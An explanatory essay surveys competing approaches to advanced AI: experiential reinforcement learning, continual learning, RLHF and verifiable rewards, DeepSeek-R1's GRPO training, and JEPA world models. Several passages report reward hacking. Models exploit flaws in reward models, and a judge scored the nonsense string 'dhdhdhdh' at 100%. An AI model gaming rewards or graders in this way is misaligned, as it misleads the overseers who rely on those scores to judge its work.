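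In 2025 Silver and Sutton thought that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. Sutton now sounds less satisfied. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. By then he and Silver had their own companies and different ideas about where an agent should get its experience.

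### Ineffable Intelligence and the simulated world

Silver left Google DeepMind because he wanted a leading laboratory to work on this approach alone. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. His company, Ineffable, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. According to Kahn, it added six "cofounders" in September 2026, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

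Two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, give the clearest account of its plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They describe a learner that uses no pretraining or imitation and discovers everything from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs "in a world built to teach it". They hope it will rediscover language and mathematics and then go beyond them.

AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of more than 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Huang and Lin attribute the increase to training without human games, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which accounts for some of it.

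Silver told WIRED that the way to get from Go to the real world is to place agents in simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and collaborate. He would not say much about what the simulations look like, but said they would let researchers watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, before it acts outside them.

Simulation lets a system gain experience much faster than it could in real time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At one hour per game, a single player would need about 560 years, playing nonstop.

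### Oak Lab and the big world

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. They want agents to learn from the world itself because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

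For the same reason, Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake". A program that generates such data describes a small world, which leaves out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand the problem to produce the right training data, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

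Javed's interviewer pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads, apparently with success. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and repair them each time they failed to match reality. He doesn't want to limit AI to problems that can justify such a team. He thinks agents should instead learn from "simulators they make themselves". These are world models, which the agent can correct as soon as a prediction fails.

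So the dispute is about who builds the simulator and what keeps it accurate. Sutton's view is closer to the 2025 paper, in which he and Silver wrote that agents would act and observe in streams of real-world experience. Silver could answer part of the objection by filling his simulation with many learning agents. The simulation would then be more complex than any one agent, as the big world hypothesis requires, and the agents could keep facing new problems. But that would not make it accurate, because a simulated chemist would learn whatever chemistry the programmers had written. Silver's approach depends on agents acquiring something in simulation that still works when the details change, such as a general ability to learn or plan.

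Oak Lab has the opposite problem. The real world is accurate by definition, but it runs at one speed, so the agent has to learn a lot from little experience. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) develops the mathematics of an agent that is part of its environment and therefore always smaller than that environment, whatever its capacity. Such an agent has a reason to keep learning, but it also needs an algorithm that can keep learning in the real world.

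### Continual learning and why networks forget

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning for as long as it is in use. A language model can use new information in a conversation, but its weights, the numbers that store what the network learned, normally stay fixed after training. If engineers simply keep updating the weights with each new example, the network loses much of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

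A model with only two weights can show why networks forget. Suppose it predicts café bills by adding a price for coffee and a price for cake. It has correctly learned that coffee costs 3, and its price for cake is still 0. It is then trained on a bill of 7 for one of each. It predicts 3, which is 4 too low. Standard training splits the correction evenly between the two weights, raising coffee to 5 and cake to 2. The model now predicts this bill correctly, but it has forgotten the price of coffee. Large networks have the same problem on a huge scale because the same weights serve many purposes.

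Developers usually avoid this by mixing old and new examples. If the model also kept seeing bills for coffee alone, it would settle on 3 and 4. Javed describes how the coding company Cursor updates one of its models on a large batch of data from many users. But an agent with its own stream of experience has no such batch, and *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) notes that Oak Lab wants its agents to learn without storing or replaying data.

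Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". His first remedy is to give every weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. If the coffee weight had a step size close to zero, nearly all of the correction would go to the cake weight, and the model would get both prices right. The network has to learn these step sizes too, so that errors mainly change the weights that aren't yet reliable.

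The second remedy addresses a different problem, which is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Networks start with random weights, and Sutton argues that training uses up the variety this provides. His team's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful. Javed doesn't think engineers could simply apply the new methods to an existing language model. He thinks they would have to train one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

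Other researchers are working on agents that learn from each experience once and then discard it. Successive experiences resemble one another, so successive updates do too, and *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) lists this among the causes of unstable learning. One method, called ObGD, limits the step size $\alpha$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{1}{\kappa\,\bar{\delta}\,\lVert z \rVert_1}\right)$$

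Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the size of the agent's prediction error, or 1 if the error is smaller. The vector $z$ is a fading record of how sensitive recent predictions were to each weight, $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and $\kappa$ is a safety factor greater than 1. If $\kappa$ is 2 and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is 50, an error of 1 limits the step size to 0.01, and an error of 10 limits it to 0.001. This keeps one surprising event from overturning everything the network has learned. Earlier researchers blamed much of the instability on Adam, the usual training method. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) compares Adam with methods like this one for robots.

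Oak Lab's larger design, which Sutton described in his 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture*, adds planning. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as an open door, and sets itself the task of bringing it about. It learns how to do this and learns a model of what happens as a result. It can then plan with "open the door" as a single step instead of thousands of small movements. MuZero learned a model and planned with it, though only one move at a time, which contradicts Sutton's statement to Sequoia Capital that no system yet does this. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

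### The exploration problem

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, with ten options at each step and a reward only at the end. An agent choosing at random would need about $10^{20}$ attempts on average, which would take more than three million years at a million attempts per second. Building a working radio or proving a substantial theorem takes many more than 20 steps. AlphaStar had a mild form of this problem when it failed to discover strategies with aircraft, and its developers solved it by training the system on human games.

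Pretraining does the same for language models, since a model that has read about radios won't begin by connecting parts at random. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data reduced the need for exploration. A learner that starts with nothing lacks this advantage, so the objection is most serious for Ineffable. Oak Lab is more open to prior knowledge. Javed doesn't object to pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones.

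One answer is to provide rewards along the way. If the agent in the example received a reward after every correct step and could continue from there, it would need only about 200 tries. Silver and colleagues call such feedback essential over long streams of experience. A hungry squirrel gets it with every nut, but an equivalent is harder to identify for an agent trying to invent calculus, which may have to work for a long time before producing anything useful.

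Agents can also reward themselves for exploring. Researchers have built agents that seek out what they can't yet predict, or that assume untried actions are good until they learn otherwise. These methods help, but a curious agent can get stuck watching random noise, because it never becomes predictable. Silver and Sutton expect the field to develop practical methods for exploring the real world, which it doesn't have yet.

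Oak's abstractions would shorten the search itself. If the agent had already learned to do the 20 steps in four groups of five, it would have to get four decisions right instead of 20. With ten groups to choose from each time, that means 10,000 attempts. But the agent would still have to discover the useful groups first. A simulation can also help, because its designers can start with easy tasks and let agents challenge one another as they improve. However, the designers would then be supplying some of the human guidance that Ineffable wants to avoid.

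In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues appeal to evolution, which produced intelligence with nothing to imitate and only survival as feedback. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learning intelligence from experience alone is impossible in principle. It is much less reassuring about the resources required, since evolution took billions of years and tested an immense number of organisms in parallel.

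### Results so far

The public record on Ineffable covers only its funding, staff and computing. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The company confirmed its new cofounders in September but declined to comment further. Huang and Lin write that Silver "is proving" that agents trained purely from an environment can develop non-human strategies, but the results they cite are from his years at DeepMind.

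Oak Lab's first published research, as Constantin describes it, is a training method called NetworkIDBD, which learned the real pattern in its data while standard training also learned the noise. The result is relevant to learning from a single stream, but it is far from the company's goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this goal is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks better hardware and the right algorithms could make it possible in five to ten years. He also expects the new methods to perform worse than established ones at first, and argues that the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept worse performance.

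## The case for language models followed by reinforcement learning and search

A reinforcement learner that starts with no knowledge may never find its first reward. Some researchers therefore start with a language model, which has already learned about most subjects from text, and want to add the reinforcement learning and search that made AlphaGo strong. Demis Hassabis is the best known of them. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes him as sure that AGI will need foundation models, large models that learn from broad data and can serve many purposes. He is unsure only whether they are a key component or the only one. He leans towards thinking that the field needs one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning.

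Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than the median human level that Genewein and colleagues use. To meet his, a system would need every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity. In January 2026 he thought such a system was five to ten years away.

Hassabis proposes combining Gemini's world model with AlphaGo's search and planning and with specialised tools. The world model supplies predictions. Google's video generator Veo, for example, has learned from videos roughly how liquids flow and objects move, and a robot could use such a model to imagine many courses of action before choosing one. The tools handle tasks that a general model does badly. Hassabis gives the example of a model that calls AlphaFold when it needs a protein's structure.

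Search needs a learned model because there are usually too many possibilities to search without one. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says that an average protein could fold into about $10^{300}$ shapes. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible, so it has to consider only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. AlphaGo's policy network did the same for moves. But Hassabis also looks for a clear objective before applying today's methods to a problem, and a lot of human work doesn't have one.

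Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and MuZero and later co-founded ReflectionAI, argues for a similar combination. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, he says that developers will run out of good human text, and that the text they have contains too little detailed reasoning because people rarely write down every step they took to reach an answer. Models have picked up some reasoning anyway, but he thinks that to get much better at it, they have to make their own attempts and learn which ones worked.

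His template is AlphaZero, which used search to improve on its network's policy and then trained the network on the result. A language model could likewise use extra computation to find a better answer than its first one, and then learn to give the better answer straight away. Training a model on its own unfiltered output makes it worse, so the method needs a way to separate good answers from bad ones.

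Antonoglou acknowledged that language-model agents were not yet reliable. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games, whereas a language-model agent might do something amazing once in ten attempts and get lost in the other nine. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But Hassabis and Manyika describe consistency as a remaining gap, because a model that solves olympiad problems can still fail at elementary mathematics when someone rephrases the question.

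### A policy that already succeeds sometimes

In the earlier task, which needs 20 correct steps in a row with ten options at each step, an agent choosing at random succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If pretraining raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 80% at every step, the agent completes the whole sequence with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, and gets its first reward after about 87 attempts on average. At 50% per step it would need about a million attempts, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. Once some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can make success more common. Raising the probability at each step from 80% to 95% would raise the success rate from 1.2% to 36%.

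In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) of the Chinese company DeepSeek explain the success of their training in much the same way. Their base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a lot of mathematics and code. It could therefore write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

Their first base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were too weak. These models did not get meaningfully better at competition mathematics, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

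### From human feedback to checkable answers

Developers first used reinforcement learning on chatbots mainly to make them helpful and well behaved. The standard method, which OpenAI used for its 2022 model InstructGPT, begins with supervised fine-tuning. This trains the base model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text.

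Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People look at several answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that ChatGPT's developers used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) for this last step, an algorithm that researchers had developed on Atari games and simulated robots.

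With a reward model, developers can score millions of answers after collecting a much smaller number of human judgements. But the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit its mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Guo and colleagues recorded a clear case in which the reward for helpfulness kept rising during training while the model got worse at programming problems.

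Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In mathematics, the language model labels its final answer and the program compares it with the known solution, giving 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs a set of tests. These checks are much harder to fool than a reward model, but they cover fewer tasks. Guo and colleagues even left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to tell whether a proof was correct.

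OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model to come from large-scale training of this kind. It learned to write out a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate reasoning steps, before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in programming contests and performed among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning, but says it was better at mathematics than at essays. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but DeepSeek published its own four months later, which is why much of the public understanding of this training comes from DeepSeek.

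### One update with eight attempts

DeepSeek's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm grades each attempt by comparing it with the rest of the group. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, with three times as much weight on each correct attempt.

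| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures have a large effect on training. Every step in an attempt gets the same grade, as in AlphaGo's first round of self-play. If the model makes two errors that cancel out, training reinforces both, and only practice on many other questions will correct this.

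If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Good training questions are therefore ones the model sometimes gets right, much as AlphaStar needed opponents it could sometimes beat. Larger groups help with harder questions, but only up to a point. If the model solves a question once in 100 tries, 92% of groups of eight will contain no correct attempt, compared with 85% of groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used. If it solves the question once in a billion tries, neither size helps. Pretraining makes the exploration problem much smaller, but exploration is still hard on questions far beyond the base model's abilities.

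The full algorithm also limits how far one update can go. For each attempt, it maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a correct attempt stops contributing once it is 20% more likely. The last term, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. AlphaStar had a similar penalty for departing from human play. But DeepSeek gave its penalty a very low weight ($\beta$ was 0.001) and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it started.

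PPO would also have needed a value function, a second network about as large as the language model. This network has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the finished one will be correct, which is difficult when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When Guo and colleagues compared the algorithms on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well. GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less computation and was easier to use.

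### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

To train R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek's largest base model, which has 671 billion parameters. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a learner needs to see. Skipping this step puts them closer to Silver than the rest of their method suggests, although they still started with a model trained on human text.

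The model received only an instruction to reason before answering, and rewards for correct answers and for following that format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. The computing cost about $200,000, not counting pretraining. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

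R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, although nobody rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped, and this may also help explain the change.

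R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning, and it was poor at following instructions and at general conversation. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked solutions. Most began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and another language model rewrote in a more readable style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an additional reward for staying in one language.
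3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers and material on writing and other general tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks, with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), stage 2 comes before stage 4 because new reasoning skills are fragile and need reliable rewards before the model can safely train on less reliable ones. In stage 4, Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on comparisons of pairs of answers made by its chatbot V3, not directly on people's preferences.

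V3 comes from the same base model as R1-Zero and R1, but DeepSeek classes it as a non-reasoning model, so it makes a useful comparison:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % correct | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming), percentile among people | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % correct | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % correct | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
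| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), % of comparisons won | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made R1-Zero far better at mathematics and science, but it remained well behind V3 at following instructions. Fine-tuning and preference rewards closed most of that gap. Training on readable examples in the first stage lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and later training recovered the loss.

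There were two reasons to doubt that R1-Zero had learned its reasoning by trial and error. The first was that the test problems, or discussions of them, might have been in the pretraining text. But R1 solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training. The second was that the pretraining text included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model could have picked up their way of reasoning. To test this, the team applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, before o1. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary chatbot training. This is evidence that reinforcement learning had a real effect. It also suggests that 7 billion parameters can be enough if the base model already knows a lot of mathematics.

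In one comparison, however, a weak model gained more from imitating a stronger one than from reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's solutions scored 72.6%. But a system meant to surpass every existing one has no stronger model to imitate, and Guo and colleagues think that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

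They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check, however complex it is for humans. They call scaling their method to tasks without such a check an open problem. Whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones dependable is also disputed.

### Reasoning at answer time

AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 Elo points by searching during play, so much of its strength came from computation after training. Language models that reason in a chain of thought also gain from computation after training. OpenAI found that o1 consistently improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each question.

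Guo and colleagues measured how R1 used this time on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. It solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

More computation alone doesn't explain this difference. GPT-4o can also use more computation by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer. With 64 answers per question, this raised its score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 averaged 79.8% with a single answer. Within a chain of thought, a model can find a mistake and try something else, but separate answers can't build on one another, so it may repeat the same mistake 64 times. The two methods can also be combined, and taking the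 most common answer raised R1's score to 86.7%.

A chain of thought resembles tree search in that the model can try one approach, abandon it and return to an earlier point. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, calls this implicit search and argues that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, though OpenAI has not confirmed the details. AlphaGo Zero's exploration bonus steered its search back to moves it had rarely tried, but nothing in a chain of thought ensures that the model will return to a neglected branch. R1 sometimes stayed on a wrong path until the end. However, a failed approach stays in the text, so the model can use what it learned from it.

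DeepSeek also tried explicit tree search in the style of AlphaGo. The team split answers into smaller parts, used a value network to guide a search through them, and trained both the language model and the value network on the solutions that the search found. Text branches far more than Go does, so the team limited how far the search could expand from each point, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on the value network at every step, and that network was hard to train. Guo and colleagues concluded that search with an existing value network can improve answers, but that getting a language model to keep improving through its own search remains a major challenge.

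They caution that one failed attempt doesn't rule the approach out. AlphaProof did combine a language model with AlphaZero's search, though only for formal proofs. Hassabis wants to take both reinforcement learning and explicit search from AlphaGo, but so far reinforcement learning has worked much better for ordinary language.

DeepSeek's training still has a looser version of AlphaZero's loop. Writing 16 attempts and checking the results is a crude search, and the training update makes the successful attempts more likely. This is close to what Antonoglou describes, with a checker in place of the value network.

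### The theoretical argument

Genewein and colleagues give a more abstract reason to expect a lot from this combination. In principle, prediction could account for most of what the ideal agent AIXI does, and training on log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, pushes a network towards ideal prediction.

Suppose a network trains on millions of sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with its own bias, with every bias equally common. To minimize its loss, the network has to give heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after one head and 4/5 after three heads in a row. Someone who didn't know the coin's bias would calculate exactly the same probabilities by using probability theory to update after each toss. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes the network toward this updating rule, without anyone having to program it.

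AIXI does the same with every process that a computer could simulate. Internet text comes from many processes, including arguments, recipes, proofs and football seasons, so a large enough network that learns to predict this text would roughly approximate AIXI's predictor. The planner that developers add would use this predictor to estimate the likely results of each course of action.

Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The arguments depend on the assumptions that the network is expressive enough and the training method powerful enough. Guarantees about an ideal predictor also don't show how closely a real one will approximate it, and brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each further improvement.

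Another difficulty is that text mostly records what other people did, and Genewein and colleagues note that watching others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. In hospital records, for example, patients on the strongest drug may die more often than others because doctors give it to the sickest. A system trained only on these records could predict the deaths very well and still be wrong about what would happen if it chose the drug itself. It could correct the error by making such choices and seeing the results. So even this argument, which relies mostly on prediction, leaves a role for experience that more text might not replace.

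AIXI also never stops learning, unlike today's language models. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is not enough for human-level AGI. They list continual learning among the missing abilities and regard it as an extension of that approach. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he hopes to combine AlphaZero's way of learning with foundation models so that the models keep learning while people use them, but he said nobody has managed this yet. Sutton wants the same ability, but he and Hassabis disagree about whether it can be developed from a language model.

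## The case that something other than reinforcement learning will decide

Sutton and Hassabis both expect reinforcement learning to supply much of what AI still lacks. Several prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, doubt this. Investors have given LeCun about as much money to prove his case as they gave Silver.

### LeCun and learning by watching

LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use, in the late 1980s. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and left in late 2025 to found AMI, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In Paris in July 2026, he argued that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats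 ChatGPT*). In September he was still arguing that language alone would never get AI into the physical world, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report of a conference talk.

AMI builds world models. MuZero had one too, but it learned its model partly by predicting rewards. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), needs no rewards. An encoder $E$ turns what the system observes, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor $P$ takes this representation and an action and predicts the next representation. In its simplest form, training minimises the gap between the prediction and what the encoder makes of the next frame:

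$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert P(E(s_t), a_t) - E(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Because the model doesn't have to predict the frame itself, it can keep track of a car passing a tree on a windy day and ignore the leaves. But the encoder could also learn to give every frame the same representation, which would make every prediction perfect and the model useless. Developers prevent this with, for example, a second penalty that forces the representations to vary. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a version that learns stably from raw pixels.

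To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It then tries out sequences of actions in its model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. *VJEPA* (2026) cites work in which a model learned from internet video, received a little extra training on the effects of actions, and could then use a robot to handle objects without having practised the task.

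*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results of such planning promising but limited. One likely difficulty is that a robot can get stuck if it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Suppose its goal is two metres away, on the far side of a wall, and the way round through a gap is about six metres. If the robot plans only three metres ahead, every route towards the gap ends farther from the goal than the robot is now, so the best plan it can find is to press itself against the wall. A value function, which is a tool from reinforcement learning, would solve this by estimating how far the robot still has to travel from each place. "Value-guided" in the paper's title refers to this addition.

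LeCun proposes a different remedy, a hierarchy of models that predict over longer and longer periods, so that a long plan needs only a few large steps. *VJEPA* notes that his original proposal did not specify how to train the hierarchy. Sutton's Oak design also relies on a learned model and large steps, so he and LeCun agree on more than their public positions suggest. They still disagree about whether rewards should shape what the system learns.

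Theory partly supports RL's advocates here. Genewein and colleagues list three problems that any general agent has to solve: acting without knowing how the world works, finding out which of its earlier actions led to a later result, and deciding when to explore. Learning to predict addresses the first problem directly. Planning with a good model can help with the second, but somebody still has to decide which experiences the model should learn from. AIXI, the ideal agent, explores only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later. A system that learns passively from video has no such reason to look in one place rather than another.

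### Karpathy and the weakness of reward

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning is "terrible", although everything before it was much worse. He objects that RL, as in DeepSeek's training, gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit, even the wrong turns. He compares learning from a single grade per attempt to "sucking supervision through a straw". He says a person would not make hundreds of attempts, and after succeeding would think about which parts of the solution had worked.

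A second language model could judge each step, but Karpathy says the model in training soon learns to fool it. In one case, the model suddenly began earning perfect rewards on math problems. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored at 100%. Engineers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses.

Karpathy also thinks the field's years of work on games were a misstep. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It made no progress because random clicking almost never earned a reward, and he concluded that such an agent needs a language model first. This supports Hassabis more than it counts against RL. Karpathy says that RL can find solutions people might never come up with. He wants perhaps three to five more advances as big as RL, including some way for models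 to review their own work.

The noise he describes is real, but much of it cancels out. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two correct, each correct attempt had a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the same pointless detour appears in half of the correct attempts (one) and half of the wrong ones (three), its total weight is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. A useful check that appears in both correct attempts and only one wrong one gets about +2.9. In a single group, a detour can still appear in both correct attempts by luck, so the method is wasteful and needs many questions to separate useful steps from pointless ones.

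Developers have been willing to pay for that waste. When Karpathy spoke, he mostly used models to complete lines of his code, and he found them poor at writing code unlike any that already existed. He expected agents to need about a decade before they could work like an employee. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 run in which AI found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, confirmed them and drafted the repairs without human help. The AI still doesn't learn on the job as an employee does, but a decade now looks like a long estimate.

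### Sutskever and poor generalisation

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model can do very well on difficult tests and still fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when the user complains.

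Sutskever suspects that the way companies use RL is part of the reason models do better on tests than in real work. Pretraining used all the available text, so nobody had to choose what to include. For RL, teams have to create the practice tasks, and it is tempting to base them on the tests that will appear in the product announcement. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He would expect a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours to have the better career.

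People might learn quickly because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving. He says that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of its time at home and sees little variety. This is a problem for LeCun's comparison, since the child may have inherited much of its understanding and learned less of it from what it has watched. But evolution had no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming, and they learn those well too. Sutskever concludes that people have a better method of learning, which machines could also use. He has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them publicly.

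Part of Sutskever's answer sounds like reinforcement learning. He says a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without an external reward, because their own value function lets them judge how badly they are doing. He also mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions may therefore be a simple value function that works in almost any situation. When Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had found value functions hard to train for language models, Sutskever said this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Even so, he thinks a value function would only make reinforcement learning faster, and that poor generalisation is a separate problem.

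Silver and Sutton could accept most of this. Sutskever imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error at work. Silver and Sutton want to build something similar, agents with long streams of experience. Sutskever's main disagreement is with companies that expect to reach superintelligence by adding more practice tasks. He thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. His evidence is mostly analogy, though, and he doesn't claim to know which of his two explanations for the models' uneven performance is right.

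### Four routes on which RL is one component

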